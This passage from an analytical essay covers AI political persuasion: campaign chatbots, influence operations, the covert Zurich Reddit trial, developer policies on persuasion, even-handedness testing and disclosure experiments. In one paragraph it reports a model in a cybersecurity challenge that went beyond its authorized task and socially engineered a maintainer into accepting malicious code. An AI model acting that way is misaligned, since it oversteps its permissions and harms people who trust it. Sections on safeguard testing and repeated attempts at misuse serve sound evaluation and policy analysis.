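The polls are evidence against a very large effect. If AI ads had moved voters by ten points after the last polls, those polls would have been wrong by fourteen points without the ads. A campaign could learn much more by randomly choosing which of several similar counties receive AI messages and then comparing how the counties vote.

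### Influence operations abroad

Governments that run secret propaganda campaigns have fewer scruples than most candidates and can keep trying between elections. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on operations from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in the first report gained a real audience or scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads. Many used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

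OpenAI can describe only the operations it catches, and the most skillful may be the hardest to catch. The first report also covers models far weaker than those of late 2026. More recent reports describe wider use. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, mentions extremist groups that use AI to recruit on a larger scale and operators who use it to produce propaganda quickly in many languages. The institute says such examples don't show how effective AI influence is.

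Recruitment by extremists matters more for escalation than the size of an operation's audience. On a scale that measures spread, an operation that reaches 200 people and draws five of them into a violent group would score far lower than one that entertains a million people without changing what they do.

The institute also describes an AI that tried to influence someone without being instructed to. In the summer of 2026, a model attempting a cybersecurity challenge went beyond its authorized task and used social engineering to get the maintainer of a software project to accept malicious code. The model was trying to complete the challenge, not to promote a political cause.

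### The attention bottleneck

Simon and Tadepalli think attention explains the gap between experiments and elections. People in an experiment have agreed to read long, informative messages, and they tend to trust the AI. Tadepalli adds that people willing to take part may not hold their beliefs very strongly. A canvasser, by contrast, has to start talking before the voter closes the door. One woman in Cleveland who receives up to five political texts a day told NPR, "You really can't tell who they're coming from."

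The format of campaign texts makes the problem worse. Convos, another firm that provides texting chatbots, recommends writing a sentence, introducing the sender and asking a question. That may be the best way to get a reply, but it gives up AI's main advantage, its ability to write long messages quickly. When Hackenburg and colleagues made an AI write messages as short and slow as a person's, it was no more persuasive than coached debaters.

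Voters may also resent being persuaded by a machine. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the United States and Britain to imagine that a campaign had contacted them about an issue they had named. The campaigner was either a person or a chatbot, and in some versions it used persuasion techniques to change their opinion. The paper's subtitle refers to "persuasion and AI penalties", so both the techniques and the use of a chatbot seem to have counted against the campaign. But participants only imagined these messages. Voters might ignore real ones, and they may be more forgiving when a real chatbot answers a question they care about.

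Campaigns also have to pay to get people's attention. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots with ordinary campaigning in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, using two survey experiments and a simulation of a real campaign. They considered both whether people receive a message and whether they accept it. Simon gives their estimate as $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 by traditional methods. At those prices, changing 10,000 votes would cost $480,000 to $750,000 with AI, a useful but not revolutionary saving on the $1 million it would cost without it.

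The cost per persuaded voter is the cost of starting a conversation divided by the share of conversations that succeed. If starting a conversation costs $6 and one in ten succeeds, each persuaded voter costs $60. Making the AI twice as persuasive would cut that to $30, as would halving the cost of starting a conversation, so persuasiveness still matters. But AI was only about one and a half times as persuasive as the elite debaters, whereas someone who has signed up for an experiment is nearly 60 times as likely to start talking as a voter in the campaign with the 1.7 percent reply rate.

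### What short experiments leave out

In an article published by the research organization Forethought, Linch places current AI somewhere between a typical person and a typical professional in persuasive ability. But Linch defines persuasion broadly, to include much that can't be measured in a fifteen-minute conversation, such as building relationships, inventing ideologies and religions, and changing which topics people are willing to consider.

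People usually join a movement through friends, over months, and stay partly because leaving would mean losing those friends. A chatbot that introduced lonely people to one another and kept them coming to meetings could build a movement even if each conversation changed few opinions. This success would not show up in experiments, and might not show up in election results, since a movement can be disruptive long before it wins votes.

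Ethical rules also limit what researchers can test, but one covert trial ignored them. Researchers in Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Other users didn't know the accounts were AI. According to Linch, the accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of real users in how often they changed minds. OpenAI had earlier placed GPT-4o at about the 78th percentile, but that figure came from contractors who rated written arguments, so the two numbers measure different things.

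The accounts also used false identities. One posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counselor specializing in abuse, and another as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Linch considers the trial unethical but thinks the deception makes it more realistic, because people who use AI to cause serious harm will lie too.

The r/ChangeMyView trial shows that AI can deceive people who are ready to listen, but not whether it can get people to listen in the first place. People who post on that forum have asked strangers to argue with them, whereas hardly anyone who gets a campaign text has asked for an argument. The trial also can't show how much of the effect came from the false identities, since a good argument from an honest account might have worked almost as well.

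### Four visions of AI's future

The fight over AI development is a useful case because the sides disagree about the future of humanity, and all of them can use AI to persuade people. Their positions overlap, but four visions recur in the debate.

Supporters of faster development expect AI to cure diseases, speed up science and make people richer. They believe delay would also cause deaths, because people would die of diseases that AI would have cured a few years earlier. Some also fear that if the United States slows down, China will get ahead and set the rules for everyone.

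Supporters of a pause think nobody yet knows how to control a machine much smarter than people, and that we might not recover from the first serious failure. The campaign group PauseAI wants an indefinite halt, while the Future of Life Institute wants to prohibit only superintelligence and has set conditions for lifting the ban.

Others want to build advanced AI but keep it under human control, so that people can always inspect it, correct it and switch it off. They disagree about how much proof of control a company should have to show before it continues. Someone who demands a lot of proof may in practice support a pause.

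A much smaller group would accept, or even welcome, a future in which machines replace humans. The roboticist Hans Moravec treated intelligent machines as humanity's descendants in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Defenders of this view argue that it doesn't matter whether minds are human as long as they flourish, and that every generation eventually gives way to successors it can't control. Most people on the other sides see this future as the catastrophe they want to prevent.

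Part of this disagreement is about facts. Two people with the same values might disagree about a pause because one puts the chance of extinction at 1 in 5 and the other at 1 in 1,000. New evidence, or a chatbot that explained the existing evidence well, could bring them closer. Facts would do less to settle whether machines should replace people, because both sides might agree on what would happen and still disagree about whether it was good.

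### Where money comes in

Much of the fight is over ordinary interests, and compromises on those are easier to describe.

| Question | Mainly about | Possible compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays for data centers' electricity? | Money | Companies pay the costs they cause |
| Who loses work to AI? | Jobs and income | Compensation or a share of the gains |
| Who may sell AI chips to China? | Market share and national power | Sales of some chips but not others |
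| Should anyone build superintelligence? | Values and beliefs about risk | A limited or temporary prohibition |
| May machines replace people? | Values | None that is obvious |

The rows are harder to separate in politics because one measure can serve several causes. A resident who votes to restrict data centers may want lower utility bills, a quieter town or a halt to superintelligence. The 46 local and state measures that passed in November 2026 therefore show strong opposition, but not which vision of the future voters preferred.

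Material interests also help explain how the parties differ. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist who trains campaigns to use AI, told NPR that Democrats are more hesitant because of debates over AI's effects on the environment, workers, and unions. A Pew Research Center survey found that Democrats are less confident than Republicans that the government can regulate AI effectively. Neither Wilson's explanation nor the survey result suggests that the parties disagree about whether humanity should survive.

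### Campaigners and fake accounts

Opponents of AI sometimes use it to campaign. Ace Parsi, a Democrat who ran for Congress in West Virginia, drafted a proposal to block new data centers that lacked local support and told CBS he was "personally pretty against AI", but his campaign used AI chatbots to text voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that he found the decision unusually difficult and defended the chatbots as a way to make people feel that someone was listening. A candidate with little money might reasonably want a cheap way to reach people in such a strongly Republican state.

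Organized groups argue over AI mostly through familiar means. The Center for AI Safety gathered signatures from hundreds of researchers and executives for a 2023 statement that ranked the risk from AI alongside that of nuclear weapons. The Future of Life Institute pays for advocacy, films and research, while PauseAI and Stop AI campaign against further AI development. On the other side, industry representatives argue against a moratorium on data centers. This advocacy is legitimate when the groups argue truthfully and under their own names, even if their message is alarming.

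A campaign over chip exports did not meet that standard. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, which reduces the chipmaker Nvidia's sales. The Midas Project found hundreds of sockpuppets, fake accounts posing as independent people, that argued for letting Nvidia sell to China. Tadepalli doubts that the accounts changed anyone's mind, and parodies their style with a line about "whether we want America to control the AI tech stack".

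The tactic in the parody could matter even if these accounts failed, because a dispute over market share may be harder to settle once people see it as a test of whether America will lead the world. But Tadepalli's judgment is the only evidence that the accounts' posts resemble AI writing, and people wrote slogans like this before chatbots existed.

### The attacks on Sam Altman's home

The clearest escalation came in 2026, when people attacked the San Francisco home of OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman twice in one weekend. *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology*, a dossier.today opinion article hostile to people who warn about extinction, describes both attacks. At about 4 a.m. on Friday, someone threw an incendiary device that set fire to an outside gate. On Sunday, police arrested two more people outside the house and found three firearms in their car. One of the two had reportedly fired a gun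 at the house. Nobody was hurt in either attack.

Police arrested a 20-year-old man over the Friday attack on suspicion of attempted murder and arson. He had joined PauseAI's public chat server on Discord about two years earlier and posted 34 messages there. Investigators had not confirmed a motive. PauseAI and Stop AI condemned the violence. The article treats both incidents as products of the same movement but offers no evidence about the motives of the two people arrested on Sunday.

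The article mainly asks why, logically, anyone who believes AI might kill everyone should stop at petitions. The question is fair, but a large danger doesn't justify an act that fails to reduce it. Burning a gate doesn't stop OpenAI from training models, and it could discredit the people who want a law. Fear of extinction alone also doesn't make someone a fanatic in the sense that Althaus and colleagues use. Still, a few of the many people who hear a warning of extinction may draw violent conclusions that the people who gave it reject.

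Sympathy for attacks can also come from other grievances. A commenter on the article rejected firebombing but claimed to understand the attackers' perspective completely. The commenter wrote about surveillance, censorship and governments cutting off people's bank accounts, and did not mention superintelligence killing everyone. One comment does not represent public opinion, but it illustrates how hard it would be to attribute hostility toward AI companies to any single vision of the future.

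### Whether AI-made persuasion drove the escalation

None of this evidence ties AI-made persuasion to the attacks. dossier.today blames books, articles and speeches by people, and the suspect's known connection to the movement was a forum where people talk to one another. The anger over data centers also has causes that don't involve chatbots. Human argument and actual events are enough to explain the evidence so far.

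AI may have contributed without leaving public evidence. Conversations with chatbots are private, and a suspect might have spent months discussing extinction with one. Finding that he had used a chatbot would prove little, because so many people do. Investigators would need to see whether his views changed during those conversations, whether the chatbot encouraged violence or argued against it, and whether he had made plans before he raised the subject.

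## Rules for how models handle political persuasion

AI models change opinions largely by supplying facts, so developers who trained them not to persuade anyone, in the hope of not inflaming political conflicts, would also keep them from answering some factual questions. Suppose a woman asks what a planned data center will do to her electricity bill, and the true answer would turn her against the project. A model that had to leave her opinion unchanged would have to withhold the answer, and she might go on supporting the project because she believes a figure that is too low.

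Banning only false claims would avoid this problem, but a campaign could still send true arguments under the names of invented people. A good rule therefore has to cover what the message contains, who is sending it, and whether recipients know what is going on.

### Five questions about a request

Legitimate advocacy is open, truthful argument for a cause by a person or group that others can identify. A developer could turn that definition into five questions about any request or deployment:

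1. Can the audience find out who is speaking?
2. Are the factual claims true?
3. Do listeners know that someone is trying to persuade them?
4. Can they easily leave?
5. Is the content free of language that dehumanizes opponents or urges violence?

If every answer is yes, the model should help, whichever side the argument supports. In the table, "check" means the answer depends on the text.

| Request | Speaker known | Claims true | Purpose known | Easy to leave | No dehumanizing or violence |
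|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed op-ed for a pause on AI | Yes | Check | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate brief against a pause | Yes | Check | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sermon against superintelligence | Yes | Check | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| 10,000 messages from invented citizens | No | No | No | Yes | Check |
| Companion chatbot that secretly steers its users' politics | No | Check | No | No | Check |
| Recruitment script calling opponents vermin | Yes | Check | Yes | Yes | No |

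The op-ed may frighten people, but a warning that superintelligence could kill everyone doesn't urge violence, and a rule against alarming arguments would silence one side of the dispute. The model should correct a misquoted survey but leave the writer's own estimate of the danger unchanged, as long as the op-ed presents it as an estimate.

A model can write an op-ed or a debate brief for a user without lying. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to think and behave, applies its honesty rules only to sincere assertions. A persuasive essay that a user requests is "performative" rather than sincere, because both the user and the model know it doesn't directly express the model's views.

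Nobody can fact-check whether building superintelligence is a sin, so for the sermon the second question applies only to ordinary factual claims, such as what a company has announced. Similarly, Anthropic lets Claude explain what a tarot card means without endorsing tarot, because the context makes clear that the explanation assumes tarot's framework. A congregation also knows that a preacher wants to persuade it, and its members can leave, though they may lose friends if they do.

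The messages from invented citizens fail even if every argument in them is sound, because they deceive officials about how many people care. The same 10,000 messages from a named campaign could pass. But developers shouldn't apply the question about identity too rigidly. Hamilton, Madison and Jay published *The Federalist Papers* under the name "Publius", and a dissident in a dictatorship may need to stay anonymous. Writing under a single pseudonym doesn't exaggerate how many people hold a view, so a developer could reasonably have its model help the dissident but refuse to invent citizens.

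The companion chatbot fails because its users think they are talking with a friend and don't know that its owner has a political aim. They may also be too attached to it to stop using it. An app that openly advertised a socialist or a Christian companion would be much easier to defend. The recruitment script fails only the last question, so the model could offer to write a version that attacks the opponents' policies without calling them vermin.

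The test has two weaknesses. A model can satisfy the question about truth while choosing only the facts that help one side. It also often can't answer the questions about identity, purpose and leaving, because it has only the request to go on. A user can claim that a letter is for his own signature and then send it under a hundred names. The company that provides the model can sometimes detect this across many conversations, but a single conversation may look innocent.

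### What developers allow

OpenAI and Anthropic both ask their models to be balanced by default. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, says a model should answer a question about raising taxes on the wealthy with the main arguments on each side. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic asks Claude to avoid offering unsolicited political opinions and to be able to describe each side's views in terms that side would accept.

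Both companies allow one-sided writing when a user asks for it. OpenAI's examples of acceptable answers include a speech for a candidate, a case for Stalin's leadership that also mentions the millions of deaths, and a critique of OpenAI. OpenAI also wants its model to comply when a user writes that taxes are bad and asks it to change their mind.

OpenAI is stricter about targeting. In one of its examples, a 41-year-old father of two daughters asks the model to argue him out of voting for a candidate. The model may give him information on subjects he cares about and general arguments for the other candidate, but it may not tailor the persuasion to him. OpenAI reasons that anyone could otherwise pose as the person they wanted to manipulate. Developers and users can't override this rule. Read strictly, it might even prohibit a sermon written to persuade evangelical parents to support a data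 center moratorium, though that sermon could pass all five questions.

The ban on tailoring messages to individuals may not prevent much harm, since tailoring adds little to a message's effect in experiments. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* also prohibit anyone from using its tools to decide which voters should receive which message. This restriction probably matters more, because choosing the audience can widen a divide even when tailoring the words would have no effect.

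The same policy bans campaign messages at scale, even if a person reviews them first. It also bans campaign chatbots that talk with the public, and fake letters from voters. Campaigns may use OpenAI's tools for internal memos and research, and for drafting speeches that a person will deliver. In an October 2026 update to *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), OpenAI said it is keeping the ban on mass messaging while the public, policymakers and campaigns work out norms for AI in politics.

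OpenAI defines campaign messaging as advocacy for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. That would cover mass texts about the data center measures on the November 2026 ballot. It doesn't clearly cover mass texts asking people to support a worldwide ban on superintelligence, although the policy's separate ban on lobbying might. The restriction is therefore clearest for elections, but much of the conflict over AI's future happens outside them.

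Anthropic used to restrict political uses more broadly, but users complained that this got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. It now prohibits political uses that are deceptive or disruptive and those that target voters. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) lists creating campaign content among the legitimate requests that Claude should fulfill. A named campaign that wanted 10,000 identical texts about a ballot measure would therefore break OpenAI's rules but not clearly Anthropic's. Yet Anthropic has also used a character trait in training that has Claude refuse to write rhetoric that someone could use for political ads. It's hard to see how a model with that trait could also help with most campaign content.

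Google's guidance for its Gemini app also favors presenting several viewpoints on contested political questions unless the user asks for a particular one. The December 2024 version of Google's prohibited-use policy banned deceptive impersonation, misleading claims about democratic processes, and passing off AI-generated content as entirely human work in order to deceive. Those bans would cover the invented citizens, though the policy did not single out campaign messaging. xAI publishes the standing instructions it gives Grok. In July 2025 these told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could support them well, which is a different aim from balance.

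The rules are least clear about covert steering. OpenAI forbids its models to pursue a political agenda of their own, and in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) it repeats a promise never to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity through hidden instructions. But developers who build on OpenAI's models have much more freedom. In one example from the Model Spec, a developer instructs the model to oppose affirmative action, and the model does so when a user asks for its opinion. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction, and it relies on its usage policies to deal with developers who use such instructions deceptively.

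Anthropic also lets companies that build on Claude configure it to reflect their own values. However, Anthropic's constitution bars them from making Claude use deceptive tactics that could harm users, and bars hidden agendas and misleading selective emphasis in Claude's sincere statements. If a companion app secretly told Claude to promote a party, the user would take Claude's political remarks as sincere, so the exception for persuasive essays shouldn't apply. As written, these rules come closer to banning such a chatbot than OpenAI's do.

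OpenAI's rules also protect less against the recruitment script than they might seem to. Developers and users can't override its bans on hateful content about protected groups, such as racial or religious ones, and on material that helps violent extremists. But if a script calls data center supporters vermin without urging violence, neither ban clearly applies. Another rule discourages gratuitous abuse, but a user can override it with an explicit instruction.

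Models also don't always follow their developers' written rules. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 followed the company's rules 79 percent of the time on average, but did worse on avoiding political manipulation. OpenAI's models did better on presenting varied political opinions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84 percent on Anthropic's rules, but the two companies' scores aren't directly comparable because their rules differ.

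In the first experiment in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) told models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to argue for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition or against raising the minimum wage. The models agreed in every conversation. This doesn't necessarily break the companies' rules, which mostly permit one-sided argument on request. But it means the rules barely limited the use of these models to persuade people about ordinary policies.

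### Testing for even-handedness

A model that will argue for any side could still argue better for one of them. Even-handedness means responding to opposed political positions with equal quality, willingness and care, and developers can test for it with paired prompts. They might ask a model for an essay in favor of a pause on AI and, in a separate conversation, for an essay against one. If it writes three detailed paragraphs for the pause and a few bullet points against it, the pair gets a low score.

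Anthropic ran such a test in November 2025 with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts included requests for essays, evidence, stories and jokes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on whether the two in each pair were equally helpful, whether they acknowledged the other side, and whether the tested model had refused.

| Model | Even-handedness score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
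| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

In April 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 95 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, little changed from Claude's earlier scores.

Anthropic's own model graded its competitors, which is a reason for suspicion, but it didn't rank Anthropic first. Its judgments about even-handedness also matched GPT-5's 92 percent of the time, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85 percent of the time. The AI graders could still share a bias. A bigger problem for the comparison is that Anthropic tested Claude with its usual standing instructions to be politically balanced, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without any standing instructions. The gap between Claude and GPT-5 may partly reflect that difference.

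The graders disagreed most about Meta's Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes graded a pair of answers as even-handed when one was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. A user who asks for an essay and gets a polite evasion has received less help than a user on the other side who gets an essay.

The test mostly covers American politics. It is based on single answers to short prompts, so it doesn't measure the drift toward a user's opinions that researchers have found in longer conversations with ChatGPT and Grok.

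A model that argues both sides equally well may still persuade people more toward one of them. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, Grok 4 raised support for the liberal position on tuition by 19 percentage points and support for the conservative position on the minimum wage by 13, although it later scored 96 percent for even-handedness. Grok may have argued both cases equally well, since people's views on tuition may have been easier to change. Developers who want to know whether their models favor one side in practice need to measure people's opinions as well as grade essays.

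OpenAI's own evaluation of political bias instead checks whether ChatGPT expresses personal political opinions, amplifies a user's emotional language, or covers only one side of a contested topic. The Ars Technica article *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* criticizes the evaluation for never defining "bias". A model could do well on this test by being bland and still write worse essays for conservatives than for liberals. A model that flattered everyone's politics equally could do well on paired prompts, but it would push opposing users further apart.

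### Persuasion in safety frameworks

AI companies also publish frameworks for the most severe risks, which list dangerous capabilities to test for and the safeguards a company will need if a model develops them. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models acting autonomously. OpenAI dropped persuasion in April 2025 because it had limited the framework to harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and concluded that persuasion did not fit its criteria. It said it would handle persuasion through the Model Spec, its restrictions on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

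Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The new threshold covers models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, resulting in severe harm. The company had already been studying the subject, including in work by El-Sayed and colleagues on how generative AI persuades and manipulates.

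In October 2024, Anthropic recognized the potential risks of highly persuasive models but said that researchers didn't yet understand the capability well enough for the company to make commitments. Meta's February 2025 framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, lists manipulation as a systemic risk, so a company can have a duty to examine it even if the company's own framework leaves it out.

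OpenAI's decision is easier to defend for ordinary political persuasion than for manipulation in general. A framework needs a threshold, and experiments don't provide an obvious one. Models would already have crossed a threshold of "more persuasive than expert humans" in text conversations, yet eight weeks of covert persuasion in everyday chats barely changed people's views. A company that had to halt at that threshold might withhold a model that poses little danger outside an experiment.

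On the other hand, usage rules mostly work after release and depend on the company noticing misuse. A threshold in a safety framework forces the company to test a model before release. It could also focus on abilities that matter more than a shift on an opinion scale, such as running a whole propaganda operation. Anthropic tested for this ability before it launched Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7. Its latest models refused nearly every task when safeguards were in place. Without safeguards, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half the tasks, though Anthropic thinks they would still need substantial human direction.

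In a separate test, Anthropic simulated people who tried to get Claude's help with influence operations step by step. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94 percent of the time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 90 percent of the time. Someone who keeps trying could still get through. If each attempt independently had a 6 percent chance of success, 20 attempts would give about a 71 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, though, and Anthropic monitors its models after release, so it could ban the account before the twentieth attempt.

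### Whether neutral rules favor one side

Critics of balance can argue that it protects whatever most people already believe. OpenAI's Model Spec accepts part of this argument. It treats refusing to discuss a controversial subject as an endorsement of the status quo, and tells models not to avoid a subject just because it is sensitive. Google was more cautious in 2024, when it stopped Gemini from answering many questions about elections.

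However, balanced answers can have a similar effect. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. Few people want machines to replace humanity, so that view would get little space. Most people will welcome that, but an early campaign against slavery would have got little space too. Models should now say plainly that slavery is wrong, according to the spec, but that exception is easy to write when nearly everyone agrees. It gives little guidance on which of today's unpopular causes will seem obviously right in a century.

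The main reply is that users can ask for the best case for an unpopular view, and the model should provide it. This only partly answers the objection, because it helps people who already know the view exists more than it helps everyone else. But the alternative is for a model to promote the unpopular views that it or its developer thinks are right. Anthropic points out that Claude talks with so many people that nudging them toward its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. If the model or its developer were wrong, the mistake would spread just as widely.

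Refusals can also favor one side, and an overall refusal rate won't show it. Suppose a model gets 500 requests for essays supporting a pause on AI and 500 for essays opposing one, and it refuses 50 of the 1,000, or 5 percent. The refusals might be evenly split, or all 50 might be of requests for essays supporting a pause, because the model misclassified warnings of extinction as incitement. Paired prompts can detect the difference, and developers could publish refusal rates for each side of each topic. They would also have to count evasive answers like those the graders disagreed about.

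The hardest objection to answer is that private companies would be deciding which visions of the future people may promote. OpenAI says it designed its rules to avoid this, because if it trained models to obey only instructions it considered good for society, it would be judging morality for everyone. Instead, it sets a limited number of firm rules and lets users and developers change most of the rest. It also argues that publishing the rules lets people tell whether a model's behavior is a mistake or a deliberate choice, and object to it.

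Publishing rules helps only if they are specific enough to check. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany says Anthropic's constitution contributes meaningfully to transparency, but notes that many parts offer broad principles instead of clear-cut rules. For example, Anthropic asks Claude to offer balanced perspectives "where relevant", which is very open to interpretation.

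For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI also asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank possible answers to sensitive prompts. Their preferences matched an OpenAI model's interpretation of the Model Spec about 80 percent of the time, and political content was one of the areas where they tended to disagree with it. OpenAI adopted some changes and rejected or postponed others. One of its reasons for caution was that people who judge a single answer don't consider what would happen if someone used the same permission to manipulate people on a large scale. That is a fair point, but it means the company made the final decision on the questions that divided people most.

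Governments may try to influence these decisions too. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic publicized its scores for even-handedness while the Trump administration was campaigning against "woke AI". A company under such pressure might shift what it treats as the political center toward the party in power, and its models could still score well if the graders made the same shift.

The five questions reduce the problem because most of them are about how people argue rather than which future they want. A supporter of faster AI development and a supporter of a pause would both have to be honest about who they are, and neither could call the other vermin. But someone still has to decide which claims are true, and AI companies have a financial stake in many claims about AI. OpenAI's rule that its models must be willing to criticize OpenAI helps, but outsiders should check that the models do this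 well. Anthropic has published its test for anyone to use, so independent researchers could add pairs of prompts for and against banning superintelligence and see whether each company's model argues equally well for both sides.

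## Limits on how persuasive AI is deployed

A developer's rules apply only to people who use that developer's models. Lawmakers, phone companies and advertising platforms can limit what people do with a persuasive model, whoever made it. The limits they might set would affect different steps by which a conversation with a model could lead to a failed compromise.

### Telling people who is speaking

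A label that identifies a chatbot as AI is meant to weaken the second link, shift, by putting people on their guard. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested such labels with 1,500 British adults. Everyone talked with the same chatbot, which was presented as campaign outreach and argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no label, a second saw a card and a permanent banner identifying the content as AI-generated, and a third saw these plus the chatbot's instructions, which included its position, its method and an order to hide its goal.

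Opinions moved 12.6 points without a label, 13.1 with the AI label, and 6.3 when people could read the instructions. The label added almost no information, since 98 to 99 percent of every group knew they had talked with an AI. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read a written message that moved them by 9.74 percentage points on average, and it made no significant difference whether the label named an AI, a human expert or nobody.

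Reading the instructions made people argue back more but did not make them significantly angrier, which is encouraging for anyone trying to calm a dispute. But an honest campaign's instructions would not include an order to hide its goal, so disclosing them might reduce the campaign's effect by less than half. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the disclosure's parts.

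Disclosing intent had less effect in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a study of shopping chatbots. Among people who were briefed beforehand and saw a "Sponsored" label, 55.5 percent chose a promoted product, compared with about 61 percent of those who got neither, and the difference was not statistically significant. This may be because shoppers already expect a shop to promote products.

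A campaign can evade the rule by writing a false disclosure. If honest campaigns lose half their effect and dishonest ones lose none, the rule gives the dishonest ones an advantage of about 6 points per conversation, so someone has to check the disclosures. Showing a card costs almost nothing, but in the experiment it made people think worse of the campaign's methods. A rich campaign can send human canvassers instead, which a small campaign may not be able to afford.

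### Warning people in advance

Someone other than the campaign can warn people about AI persuasion in general. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand tested a short text explaining that people can prompt AI models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may emphasize one side. In their first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing with GPT-4.1. The warning reduced persuasion by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale that combined four opinions with a choice between two charities. In the second, 1,216 people each discussed one of 15 political topics with Grok 4.5, and the warning reduced persuasion by 3.2 points, just short of statistical significance. Also telling people which side the AI would take made little additional difference.

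Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings cut persuasion by 48 percent overall (95 percent interval 37 to 60). That number is an average of percentage reductions. The average reduction in points was 2.1, about a quarter of the 8.4-point average shift without a warning, so the 48 percent figure depends partly on the method of averaging. The warnings didn't significantly reduce general trust in AI. The experiments didn't compare accurate persuasion with misleading persuasion, so they can't show whether the warnings made people more discerning or just more resistant to persuasion.

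DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested warnings against an AI that was trying to correct mistakes. Their 2,144 American participants each held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT had three rounds to change the person's mind, with instructions not to make up evidence. Before the conversation, people were randomly assigned to one of four conditions:

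- No information.
- A note that AI systems can be biased despite efforts to make them balanced.
- A warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party the person opposed.
- The same warning, plus facts linking OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to that party and a photograph of him with one of its leaders.

Among people given no information, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 after the warning about training data and by 0.86 after the version with Altman, so these warnings reduced persuasion by 23 and 28 percent. The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34 percent with no information to 22 percent with the strongest warning. The warned participants stayed engaged in the conversation, writing more and arguing more. The general note about bias had no measurable effect.

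A warning can therefore weaken persuasion toward the truth, if the economists are right. Orchinik and Rand's chatbot argued against whatever most people already believed, so their warning must have protected some accurate views and some mistaken ones. DiGiuseppe and Robison's general note did not weaken accurate corrections, but they didn't test it against false claims. Neither experiment identified a warning that weakens false persuasion more than true persuasion. Until someone finds one, the safest assumption is that an effective warning weakens both.

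The same is true of persuasion that divides people and persuasion that unites them. In the earlier example of a divided town, the 40-point gap grew to 60 when each group heard its own side and shrank to 20 when each heard the other side. A warning that halved every effect would change those results to 50, which is an improvement, and 30, which is worse.

Campaigns can't easily evade a warning from a school or a phone maker, though people may stop noticing it. A politician could also misuse warnings by telling supporters that any AI that contradicts them works for the other party. Warnings cost campaigns nothing, but they hurt those that depend on chatbots more than those that can afford canvassers.

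### Banning invented people

A ban on fake people and coordinated fake accounts limits reach, because these accounts enter conversations under false pretenses. It may also reduce division. If a council receives 200 real letters on each side of a data center proposal and 600 fake letters in favor, support appears to be 80 percent instead of 50. Opponents who discover the fraud may then distrust the 200 real supporters too.

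The Zurich trial on Reddit and the accounts that argued for chip sales to China show that people do deploy persuasive AI. But no experiment shows how much a ban would reduce hostility.

The easiest way around a ban is to pay real people to post what an AI writes, and rich campaigns can more easily afford to. Honest campaigns lose almost nothing from a ban unless platforms enforce it by making everyone prove their identity, which would expose dissidents and people who fear their employers. Platforms could instead verify privately that each account belongs to a different person and still allow pseudonyms.

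### Restricting personal data

Restrictions on data mainly address division, because data help a campaign contact only its own side. This argument rests mostly on arithmetic and indirect evidence. A direct test would compare similar places where campaigns could and couldn't target individuals.

Campaigns can choose an audience without personal data by advertising outside churches or in a forum for electricians, and a chatbot can learn what a voter cares about by asking. The restriction is hardest on new groups. A party with 200,000 members can write to people who have already given it their details, while a group that started last month may have 300 addresses and no legal way to find likely supporters except by advertising to everyone.

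### Capping automated volume

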